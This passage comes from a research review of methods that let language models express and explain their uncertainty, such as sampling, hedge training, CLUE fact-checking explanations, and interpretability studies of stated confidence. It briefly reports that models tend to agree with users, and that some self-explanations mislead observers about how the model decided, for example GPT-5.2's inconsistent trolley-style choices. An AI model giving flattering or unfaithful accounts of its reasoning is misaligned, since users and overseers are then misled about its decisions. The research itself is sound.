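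GPT-4 graded the reasons from 1 to 10 by how well they explained the disagreement among sampled responses. SaySelf averaged between 7.4 and 8.6 on five datasets and 5.5 on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions allow few different answers. When Mistral explained its confidence without special training, it averaged between 5.9 and 7.8. On 200 questions, GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.89 with those of two PhD students.

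These grades probably distinguish a sensible reason from a poor one, but they may miss smaller faults. GPT-4 also wrote the reasons used in training, so it may favour their style. Kirchhof and colleagues used a prompt modelled on SaySelf's for the language-model judge that did no better than a coin flip in their harder comparison. That judge was much smaller than GPT-4, but the result still shows that a judge can overlook a missing alternative.

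Xu and colleagues also argue that writing reasons improves the confidence figures. When they left the reasons out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than chance. But it was higher, between 0.53 and 0.61, when they also left out the confidence labels. It is hard to see why removing more of the training data would help, so these results only weakly support their argument.

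### Training only the hedge

It may be easier for a model to learn how much to hedge than to learn which alternatives to list. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models how much to hedge with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA. For each answer, they computed the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, then looked up a matching hedge in a table based on how people interpret such phrases. A second model rewrote the answer to include the hedge.

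Six of the ten answers about the architect give 1961. Each of those six agrees with five of the other nine answers, so its confidence is 0.56, which corresponds to "likely" in the table. Each 1964 answer gets 0.22, or "unlikely", and the 1958 answer gets 0, or "impossible". All ten hedged answers go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each year about as often as before. The method needs no answer key, because the labels depend only on the model's own answers.

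The table shows the resulting cMFG scores on PopQA, which measure how well the wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

OLMo 2 13B used the whole range of hedges, so hedging every answer equally doesn't explain its score. Choosing among the hedges at random would have given only about 0.67. The skill also carried over to other question sets, with scores of 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets.

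Some of the hedges are misleading. After training, OLMo 2 13B called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions. For example, it replied that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed the film *Two of Us*. A reader would think the model has evidence against Michell, but the phrase only means that the model rarely gives that name. "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would be clearer. Eikema and colleagues found that other sets of hedges work just as well in training, so a developer could replace the worst phrases.

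### Rewriting the answer after sampling

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* leaves the model as it is and edits the answer afterwards. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, sample 20 answers, group them by meaning and take one from the largest group. They then correct that group's share, μ, using questions with known answers:

μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

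The logit is ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)), and σ reverses it. A regression chooses w and b so that the corrected confidence fits how often such answers were right. If answers with 60% agreement were right only 45% of the time, the architect's 0.6 would become about 0.45. The software then retrieves five hedges from a list of hedges with confidence ratings, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. The user might read "It could have been 1961".

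Yeh and colleagues tested five open models on three question sets. Agreement between samples was the best starting point overall, ahead of token probabilities and the confidence expressed in the original wording. Using it cut the calibration error of the final text by 45% to 59% when the correction came from the same question set, and by 30% to 62% when it came from a different one. The rewritten answers were also better calibrated than answers from a model simply told to hedge.

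Three small language models stood in for readers and judged how confident the text sounded. The same three had rated the hedges on the list, which favours the method because it could choose hedges based on those models' ratings. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but people might still see a smaller improvement.

### A failed plan and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train the small model Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a useful percentage without sampling, and registered the plan in advance. Before training, the model stated close to full confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. It was right 57.2% of the time, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554.

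Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times and set the target confidence for each question by how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The target depends on correctness rather than agreement, so if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the target is 5%, whereas a label based on agreement would be close to 100%.

Under the plan, training used only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, 87% of which had a target confidence of 95%. The model had almost no examples of low confidence and could fit the data well by always stating 95%. After training, the AUROC was 0.509 and accuracy had fallen to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

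Cacioli then trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 from a score based on token probabilities. In a control run, which assigned the same targets to questions at random, the AUROC was only 0.501, so the model must have learned from the targets and not just the format.

The rescued model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but both figures were too extreme. The training data explain this, since the model had got 85% of the questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Accuracy was 49.7%, about the same as after the failed attempt, so the false answers in the training data don't seem to have caused the drop in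 accuracy.

Cacioli's comparison of the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples is misleading, because the 0.999 comes from counting correct answers, which requires an answer key. The evidence for the rescue is also limited to a single training run of one small model. It is more certain that a model can't learn when to express doubt from training examples that contain almost none.

### Sampling for each answer or training in advance

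These methods do their sampling either for each question a user asks or once, before anyone uses the model.

| Method | Answers generated per user question | Preparation | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of samples | 10 or 20, plus the summary | None | Several alternatives and how likely each is |
| Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration | 20, plus the rewrite | A list of hedges and a correction based on known answers | One hedged answer |
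| SaySelf | 1 | 9 million sampled responses, GPT-4's explanations, two stages of training | An answer, a reason and a number |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 1 | About 57,000 sampled answers, one stage of training | One hedged answer |
| Rescued Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 20,000 sampled answers, one stage of training | An answer with 5% or 95% |

In Kirchhof and colleagues' test, computing time grew more slowly than the number of samples. A plain answer took 1.6 seconds on average, a summary of ten samples 3.7 seconds and a summary of twenty 4.5 seconds. But the answers were short, and a customer who pays by the token would pay for every sample.

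For a busy service, training soon takes less computation than repeated sampling. After 5,654 questions, a developer who samples ten answers to each will have generated as many answers as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning needed for its training data. Reaching SaySelf's total would take 900,000 questions. Preparing the data for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning took 15 hours, and training took about 2.5 hours on one high-end processor. But the labels describe one model's answers, so a developer would need to repeat the work for each new model.

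Sampling is more faithful because the summary draws on answers the model has just given to the same question, while a trained model has to predict how its answers would disagree. Eikema and colleagues show that a model can learn to predict roughly how much they would disagree, even on unfamiliar question sets. No comparable evidence shows that it can learn to name the competing answers. Fine-tuning on summaries failed at this, and SaySelf's grades are too coarse to show whether its training succeeded. For now, sampling is the better choice for a user who needs to know about 1964.

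Neither a summary of samples nor a hedge learned from agreement would express any doubt about an error that the model repeats every time. Yeh and colleagues' correction would lower the confidence of every unanimous answer by the same amount, which helps on average but doesn't distinguish the false ones from the true ones. Of the labels used in these experiments, only Cacioli's teach a model to doubt an answer it gives every time.

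## Explaining what causes the doubt: the CLUE fact-checking system

A summary of sampled answers can show a user that 1964 is the main alternative to 1961, but not why the model gives both answers. The reason is especially useful when the user can also read the documents the model works from. Suppose a fact-checker asks a model to assess the claim "The architect was born in 1961" and supplies two sources, an obituary that gives 1961 and a museum website that gives 1964. If the model replies "Supported, and I am 73% confident", the fact-checker learns that the answer may be wrong, but not that the sources disagree. The same 73% could come from a vague source or from a sentence that the model misread, and the fact-checker would need to check for each of these in a different way.

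*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE, a system that makes a model explain its uncertainty by citing the passages that agree or conflict.

### From three verdicts to an explanation

CLUE has four steps.

1. The model reads the claim and both sources. Software takes its scores for three possible verdicts (supports, refutes, neutral), turns them into probabilities and computes their entropy.
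2. The software looks for pairs of phrases, or spans, that the model links across two of the three texts. It uses attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. From the last layer it picks the attention head (one of many parallel sets of such weights) that matters most to the verdict. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly linked tokens into pairs of spans.
3. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The three pairs with the highest attention scores go on to the last step.
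4. The model receives these pairs in its prompt, gives a verdict and explains how they affect its confidence.

In the architect example, the model might give "supports" a probability of 0.73, "refutes" 0.20 and "neutral" 0.07. The entropy is then

H = −(0.73 × ln 0.73 + 0.20 × ln 0.20 + 0.07 × ln 0.07) ≈ 0.23 + 0.32 + 0.19 = 0.74 nats

With three possible verdicts, the entropy is at most ln 3, or about 1.10. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs only one pass through the model, but it measures only doubt about the verdict.

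The three pairs might be the claim's "1961" and the obituary's "1961" (agree), the claim's "1961" and the museum's "1964" (disagree), and the two sources' years (disagree). The explanation could read: "The obituary agrees with the claim, which makes me more confident. The museum gives 1964, which conflicts with both and makes me less confident." The fact-checker now knows to look for a birth record or find out where the museum got its date.

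A second version of CLUE also steers the model to write about the chosen spans. While the model writes, the software multiplies the attention on every token outside those spans by 0.01 and rescales the weights. It does this in the 100 attention heads that changed the entropy most when Sun and colleagues switched them off one at a time.

An explanation like the one about the museum contains two claims: that the sources disagree, and that their disagreement caused the model's doubt. The fact-checker can confirm the first by reading the sources, but no reader can confirm the second. CLUE doesn't establish the second claim either, because it selects spans by attention and never checks whether removing the conflict would lower the entropy.

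A plain explanation takes 15 seconds, and CLUE's extra steps add about two more. However, CLUE needs the model's attention weights, so it can't explain a closed model's uncertainty.

### What the system wrote about windmills

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used CLUE on the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged the claim false with a certainty of only 31%, although both sources contradict it. The first is a fact-check of a misquoted text. According to the original text, a windmill on a good site could make up for the energy used to build it in three years or less. According to the second source, turbines don't take more energy to produce than they generate.

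CLUE's explanation cites the first source three times and the second not at all. It treats the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support for the claim, although they come from a sentence denying that a professor said this. The explanation may still describe the model's processing accurately, since the model could have matched the words and missed the denial. In that case, the low certainty would have come from a misreading rather than a conflict between sources. Warren and colleagues also had the same model explain its verdict instead of its uncertainty. That explanation gave the three-year figure and cited both sources, so it would probably help a fact-checker more.

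Errors in the earlier steps also reach the final explanations. Sun and colleagues manually checked 150 pairs of spans from health claims and found that 35 included a fragment, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, usually by labelling an agreement as unrelated, and 13 of the mislabelled pairs appeared in the explanations.

### Inserting a word to test the explanation

To test whether the explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues devised a measure called Entropy-CCT. The software inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, recomputes the entropy and checks whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word. If inserting "reportedly" before "born" raises the entropy from 0.74 to 0.90, but inserting "wooden" before "architect" raises it only to 0.75, a faithful explanation should be more likely to mention "reportedly"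 than "wooden".

The score is the correlation between the size of the entropy change and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = (average change if mentioned − average change if not) ÷ standard deviation × √(m × (1 − m))

Here m is the share of inserted words that the explanations mention. A score of 0 means there is no relation between mentioning a word and its effect on the entropy, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to mention words that had less effect.

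Sun and colleagues tested three open models on 600 health claims (HealthVer) and 600 claims from fact-checking websites (DRUID), with 12 insertions per claim. For comparison, they simply prompted the model to find the important agreements and conflicts by itself.

| Claims and model | Plain prompt | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo 2 13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
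| HealthVer, Gemma 2 9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5 14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo 2 13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma 2 9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Plain prompting scored below zero in all six settings, so asking these models why they were unsure gave worse than no information about which inserted words had mattered. CLUE raised every score above zero, but only slightly. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. On the health claims, two of the three scores with steering are too small to distinguish from zero. The tests also overstate the significance of the results, because they treat the 12 insertions into one claim as independent.

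The negative scores may not apply to other settings. When Sun and colleagues gave Qwen three sources per health claim instead of two, the plain prompt scored 0.08. With two sources and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the plain prompt scored 0.12, higher than any score in the main test. CLUE with steering still did better in both cases (0.13 and 0.18), so it seems to help in general. The negative scores for plain explanations, however, may be limited to small models without reasoning.

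The explanations also leave out much of what CLUE selects. In the main test, they mentioned at most 44% of the chosen pairs, even with steering. Without steering, OLMo mentioned only 8% on DRUID. The reasoning model mentioned 67%, but CLUE had not chosen almost two-thirds of the pairs it discussed.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test's random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural text. A phrase like "wooden architect" could raise the entropy just because it is odd, and a sensible explanation might omit it. Other tests might also give a different result. Sun (2026) found in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that training models to do better on one test of faithful reasoning often did not improve their scores on others, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

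### Whether people prefer the explanations

Sun and colleagues also had 12 people rank three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the plain prompt and one from each version of CLUE. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. These results don't show a clear preference for CLUE, because two of the three explanations came from it and random ranking would put one of them first 67% of the time.

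The average ranks differed only slightly. For helpfulness, the plain prompt averaged 2.03 and the two versions of CLUE averaged 1.89 and 1.87, where 1 is best. For overall quality, the averages ranged only from 1.91 to 1.97. The raters also agreed little with one another. Of the 20 agreement scores, 18 were below 0.16, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These ratings are compatible with a slight preference for CLUE but are weak evidence that people find it more useful.

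### Whether the explanations change decisions

Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations of uncertainty help people decide when to rely on a model. They recruited 208 people online and showed each person eight claims, each with the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two sources they could click to open. One group also saw CLUE-style explanations of the uncertainty, lightly edited by the researchers, and another saw explanations of the verdict. A third group instead saw a sentence that repeated the verdict and the percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

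| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was correct | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the sources | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The differences in how often people used the predictions were not statistically significant. People who saw explanations of uncertainty accepted the fewest wrong predictions, but also the fewest correct ones, which suggests slightly more caution rather than better judgment. They found the explanations helpful, though no more so than explanations of the verdict. Some called them contradictory and confusing, while others used them to spot errors in the model's logic.

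People read less when they had an explanation. A little over half of them opened every source, compared with 83% of those without one. Both groups made about equally good decisions, so the explanations may have saved people some work. But reading less could be dangerous if the documents were longer or the explanation was more misleading.

The experiment was a hard test for CLUE because everyone could see the percentage and read the sources. Most people said they relied on the sources, which were short and one click away. A fact-checker with fifty pages to read might gain more from an explanation that points to the conflicting sentences. Because everyone had the sources, the study doesn't show whether an explanation is better than a percentage alone when people can't read them. The participants were also not professional fact-checkers.

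### Blood cells and misplaced reassurance

In medicine, an explanation of uncertainty can show which test to do next. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) describe a screening model that wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. Their method attributed 0.48 of the model's overall uncertainty of 0.916 to the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this remarked that one would need to know how much the man smoked, a specific question that a doctor would not have known to ask from the overall figure alone.

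Wang and colleagues then tested the method with five medical experts, using nine microscope images of blood cells. Their system is an image classifier rather than a language model, and it explains its uncertainty by highlighting parts of the image. The experts first saw the prediction with an uncertainty score and said whether they agreed. They then saw the highlighted image and said whether it had changed their confidence.

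When the experts saw only the score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The highlights generally lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty and raised it in correct ones. But on wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the highlights raised confidence in four of 15 responses. In all four, the expert explained that the system had highlighted the same features they were unsure about.

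This agreement looks more like a warning, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a partly reassuring explanation for the mixed result. A system that recognizes the difficult part of an image seems competent, so the expert trusts its answer more, even though the system may not have resolved the difficulty. An explanation in words could have the same effect. If a model correctly points out the conflict between the obituary and the museum, a fact-checker might be persuaded that it has also chosen the right year. The study is far too small to show how often this happens, but the experts' reasons make the effect plausible.

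### Plausible, faithful or useful

The disagreement over CLUE's explanations is part of a wider dispute about self-explanations, in which a model describes in words how it reached an answer. Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model really produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that self-explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful, for three reasons:

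- A model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to a record of how it produced that answer.
- Asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the explanation may describe a decision that the model would not otherwise have made.
- Models tend to agree with users and can invent facts, so they can give a coherent justification for a wrong answer.

Only the first of these would make faithful self-explanation impossible in principle, and it is the most open to dispute. A model has no written record of its computations, but the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so information about how it produced the answer could influence the explanation. Experiments, including ones on the model's activations, are needed to test whether this happens.

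Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the experiments that alter a model's input. Answers vary from run to run even when the input stays the same, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter them. A model may also ignore the input and answer from memory. These objections apply to Entropy-CCT as well, although it avoids some of the random variation by using probabilities instead of sampled verdicts.

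Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them. For instance, a hallucination detector could signal that an answer may be wrong, and the model could put that signal into words a non-expert understands. CLUE already works roughly like this, since it uses the model's attention to pick out spans of text and the model only writes the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model may distort the signal, so they recommend a fixed output format and a separate check of the text.

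Faithfulness still matters under this proposal, as they acknowledge, because acting on an unfaithful explanation is unsafe. The danger depends on what the person does with the explanation. If a fact-checker reads that the obituary and the museum disagree and looks up the birth record, it hardly matters whether the conflict really caused the model's doubt. It matters much more if a developer removes the museum's website from the system to make its verdicts more certain.

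### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne and colleagues tested faithfulness without looking inside the model. An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability.

In one of their tasks, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. The observer makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The patients come from real data, which avoids artificial insertions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

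gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains between 11% and 37%. Explanations of medical and business decisions were generally more informative than those of moral choices, where the average gain was only 6%.

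A model's own explanations also did better than ones written by other models that had given the same answer. In the Gemma 3 family, the gain was 35.0% with the model's own explanations and 33.2% with another model's. Across five families, the advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence against the view that models have no knowledge of their own decisions. But another model's explanations produced around nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from having a reasonable argument for the answer, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

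Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, which Mayne and colleagues define as leading all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

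None of this directly tests explanations of doubt. In a preliminary result, explanations helped observers more when the model stated higher confidence, which suggests that explanations of doubt may be harder to get right. If the result holds up, self-explanations are least informative when the model states low confidence, which is when users most need them.

People may also benefit less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanation of a related answer and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points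 for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one.

The participants' notes show that explanations helped when the answer to the new question depended on a condition the explanation had named. One participant read that the United States has programmes providing free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Explanations misled participants when they contained a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer to the new question. For example, another participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly switched to predicting that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

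## Where a stated confidence comes from: a study inside Gemma 3

Suppose a model answers "1961", and the user then asks how sure it is. The model might work out its confidence at that moment by going back over the question and the answer, or it might look up an estimate it already formed while processing the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested which of these happens. They also asked whether the stated confidence reflects only token probabilities or something more.

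A model's own account of its doubt may not reflect what caused that doubt, so researchers at Google DeepMind altered the model's activations and measured how its stated confidence changed. They mainly studied the company's open model Gemma 3 27B.

### The line break and the colon

Gemma first answered trivia questions. The researchers then put each question and its answer in a new prompt, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:". The resulting confidence levels were moderately informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

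The experiments concentrate on two tokens: the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end, where the model states its confidence. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and each layer updates the activations of every token. A token can take in information only from earlier tokens, so at the line break the model has not yet reached the request for a confidence level. If the activations there contain an estimate that affects the later statement, the model must have formed it without being asked.

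### Five ways to interfere with a confidence

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations. Kumaran and colleagues took the average activations from 25 questions where Gemma rated its answer almost certain to be right and subtracted the average from 25 where it rated its answer as having no chance. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference reflects confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

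Patching damages the input, then restores the original activations at one spot. When the researchers replaced the answer with an average of other answers, Gemma's confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Restoring them at the colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, but this was bound to happen because the model computes its next word directly from those activations.

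Noising, the reverse test, leaves the answer intact and replaces the activations at one position with an average over other questions. Doing this at either the line break or the colon partly disrupted the stated confidence, and the effect again appeared in earlier layers for the line break.

These results could also arise if the line break held only information about the answer, such as the year 1961, and the model worked out its confidence from that later. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions. When they replaced the line-break activations from a question Gemma had answered confidently with those from one it had answered with low confidence, the stated confidence fell. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the line break must carry a level of confidence that can still change the stated confidence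 when moved to an unrelated question.

The fifth method, attention blocking, stops one token from taking in information from another. For this test the researchers mostly used a very short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Share of confidence digits that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the colon | About 10%, the same as for an irrelevant token | – |
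| From the answer to the line break | About 20% | 22–28 |
| From the line break to the colon | About 21% | 30–36 |

So the information seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves a stored confidence rather than computing one when asked.

The results for the longer prompt are less clear. Blocking the direct connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information can travel through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions in between. Hiding the answer from every later token changed the stated level in 70% of cases. When the researchers let only the line break read the answer, the level still changed in 40%. Tokens in the instructions therefore seem to take much of their information straight from the answer, and some of the confidence may form in those tokens,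 after the request has begun. The experiments show that Gemma stores an estimate early, but they don't rule out that it also computes part of its confidence later. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored estimate the dominant route, but not the only one.

### More than token probabilities

To find out what the stored estimate contains, the researchers tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities: their average, minimum, maximum and variance (all on a logarithmic scale), and the values for the first and last tokens. They then added the activations at the line break to the same regression. R² is the share of the variation in confidence that a regression predicts on new questions:

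R² added by activations = R² with both − R² with probabilities alone = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

Token probabilities thus explain only a tenth of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations explain an additional share almost four times as large. A further test supports this finding. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of its answer at the position just before the answer, and interfering with that position did not change the stated confidence.

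Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a "richer evaluation" of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was slightly worse than average token probability at separating Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), suggests what the additional information may be. Four non-reasoning models stated their confidence in an answer, then chose whether to keep it or abstain. Stated confidence predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After removing the part shared with token probabilities, what remained still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activations just after the answer indicated whether the model would abstain, before the prompt mentioned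 that option. On this account, "I am 90% confident" mostly means that the model is ready to keep its answer.

### How far the result extends

The main findings held when Kumaran and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They held only partly in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, where patching and swapping the line break worked but noising it had no effect. Magistral's written reasoning also carried information about confidence, especially in its last token, so the model probably didn't need the line break. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "almost certain", which left few doubtful ones to study.

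The study tested three models, none larger than 27 billion parameters, and their answers were only a few words long. A biography contains many claims that deserve different levels of confidence, and nobody has shown where a model would store those levels. In the main experiments, the models also had to state their confidence without reasoning first, which is not how most current models work. The prompt began by telling the model what it had answered earlier, which may itself encourage an evaluation, so the result might be weaker in an ordinary chat. The effects were also partial throughout. Restoring the line break at a single layer recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, though full recovery was unlikely because the damage at all other positions remained.

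### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

A model can contain a good estimate of its accuracy and still state a bad one if the statement draws on something else. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They had each model attempt every question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict its share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

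Each probe defines a direction in the space of possible activations along which its prediction rises. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

This number is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. Miao and Ungar got stronger evidence by removing the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence and training the accuracy probe again. The probe kept between 72% and 96% of its predictive power, depending on the layer, so most of the information about accuracy lies outside those ten directions.

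The models rated their chances before attempting the problem, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given, so the two studies may concern different kinds of confidence. The similarity also depended on the method, rising to 0.26 in one layer when Miao and Ungar computed the directions by subtracting average activations, as in steering.

When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and argue that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of success. The name is doubtful because their prompt asked for the confidence first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result is therefore no reason to reject the earlier finding by Yoon and colleagues that written reasoning improves calibration.

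Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence, steering it towards the probe's estimate for each question. On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer with such a probe could display its estimate without steering, so the correction is more interesting as evidence that the models' activations contained a much better estimate of their accuracy than the confidence they stated.

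### Confidence in whatever the model said

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. They collected wrong answers that a model had rated with high confidence and replaced each one in the prompt with the correct answer. For the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, they traced which connections inside the network accounted for the drop.

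Removing a set of 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different question sets.

Oddly, replacing a wrong answer with the correct one lowered confidence. Zhao and colleagues examined this by trying other replacements in the Qwen model. Asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, the model might answer "architect". Changing this to "priest" or even "board game" lowered confidence about as much as changing it to "politician". On average, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 points with the correct answer, 7.7 with another plausible wrong answer and 8.7 with an unrelated phrase.

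So the circuit raises confidence in whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. The researchers found it among wrong answers because that is where they looked. This fits the finding that stated confidence depends more on the model's commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is correct.

Weakening the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, the ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen. But the Llama setting with an ECE of 0.020 had a worse Brier score than a milder one (0.161 against 0.146), which suggests that the stronger intervention also removed useful information. Platt scaling is a much simpler correction that adjusts the stated confidence using questions with known answers. It had a lower ECE than either type of intervention in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, so the circuit is more useful for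 explaining stated confidence than for correcting it.

Cacioli reads the orthogonality and circuit studies together as a failure of readout, in which the model has a useful signal but its stated confidence does not reflect it. The evidence on commitment allows another reading, in which the stated confidence may reflect a signal quite accurately, but the signal measures how ready the model is to keep its answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. It is hard to tell from a bad percentage alone which reading applies, and both could be true of the same model.

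### When the hedge and the samples disagree

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a distinct direction for hedging in models' activations. They took the activations for questions that a model answered with strong doubt and subtracted the activations for questions that it answered flatly. Adding the difference to the activations made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction computed from trivia questions also worked on two other question sets.

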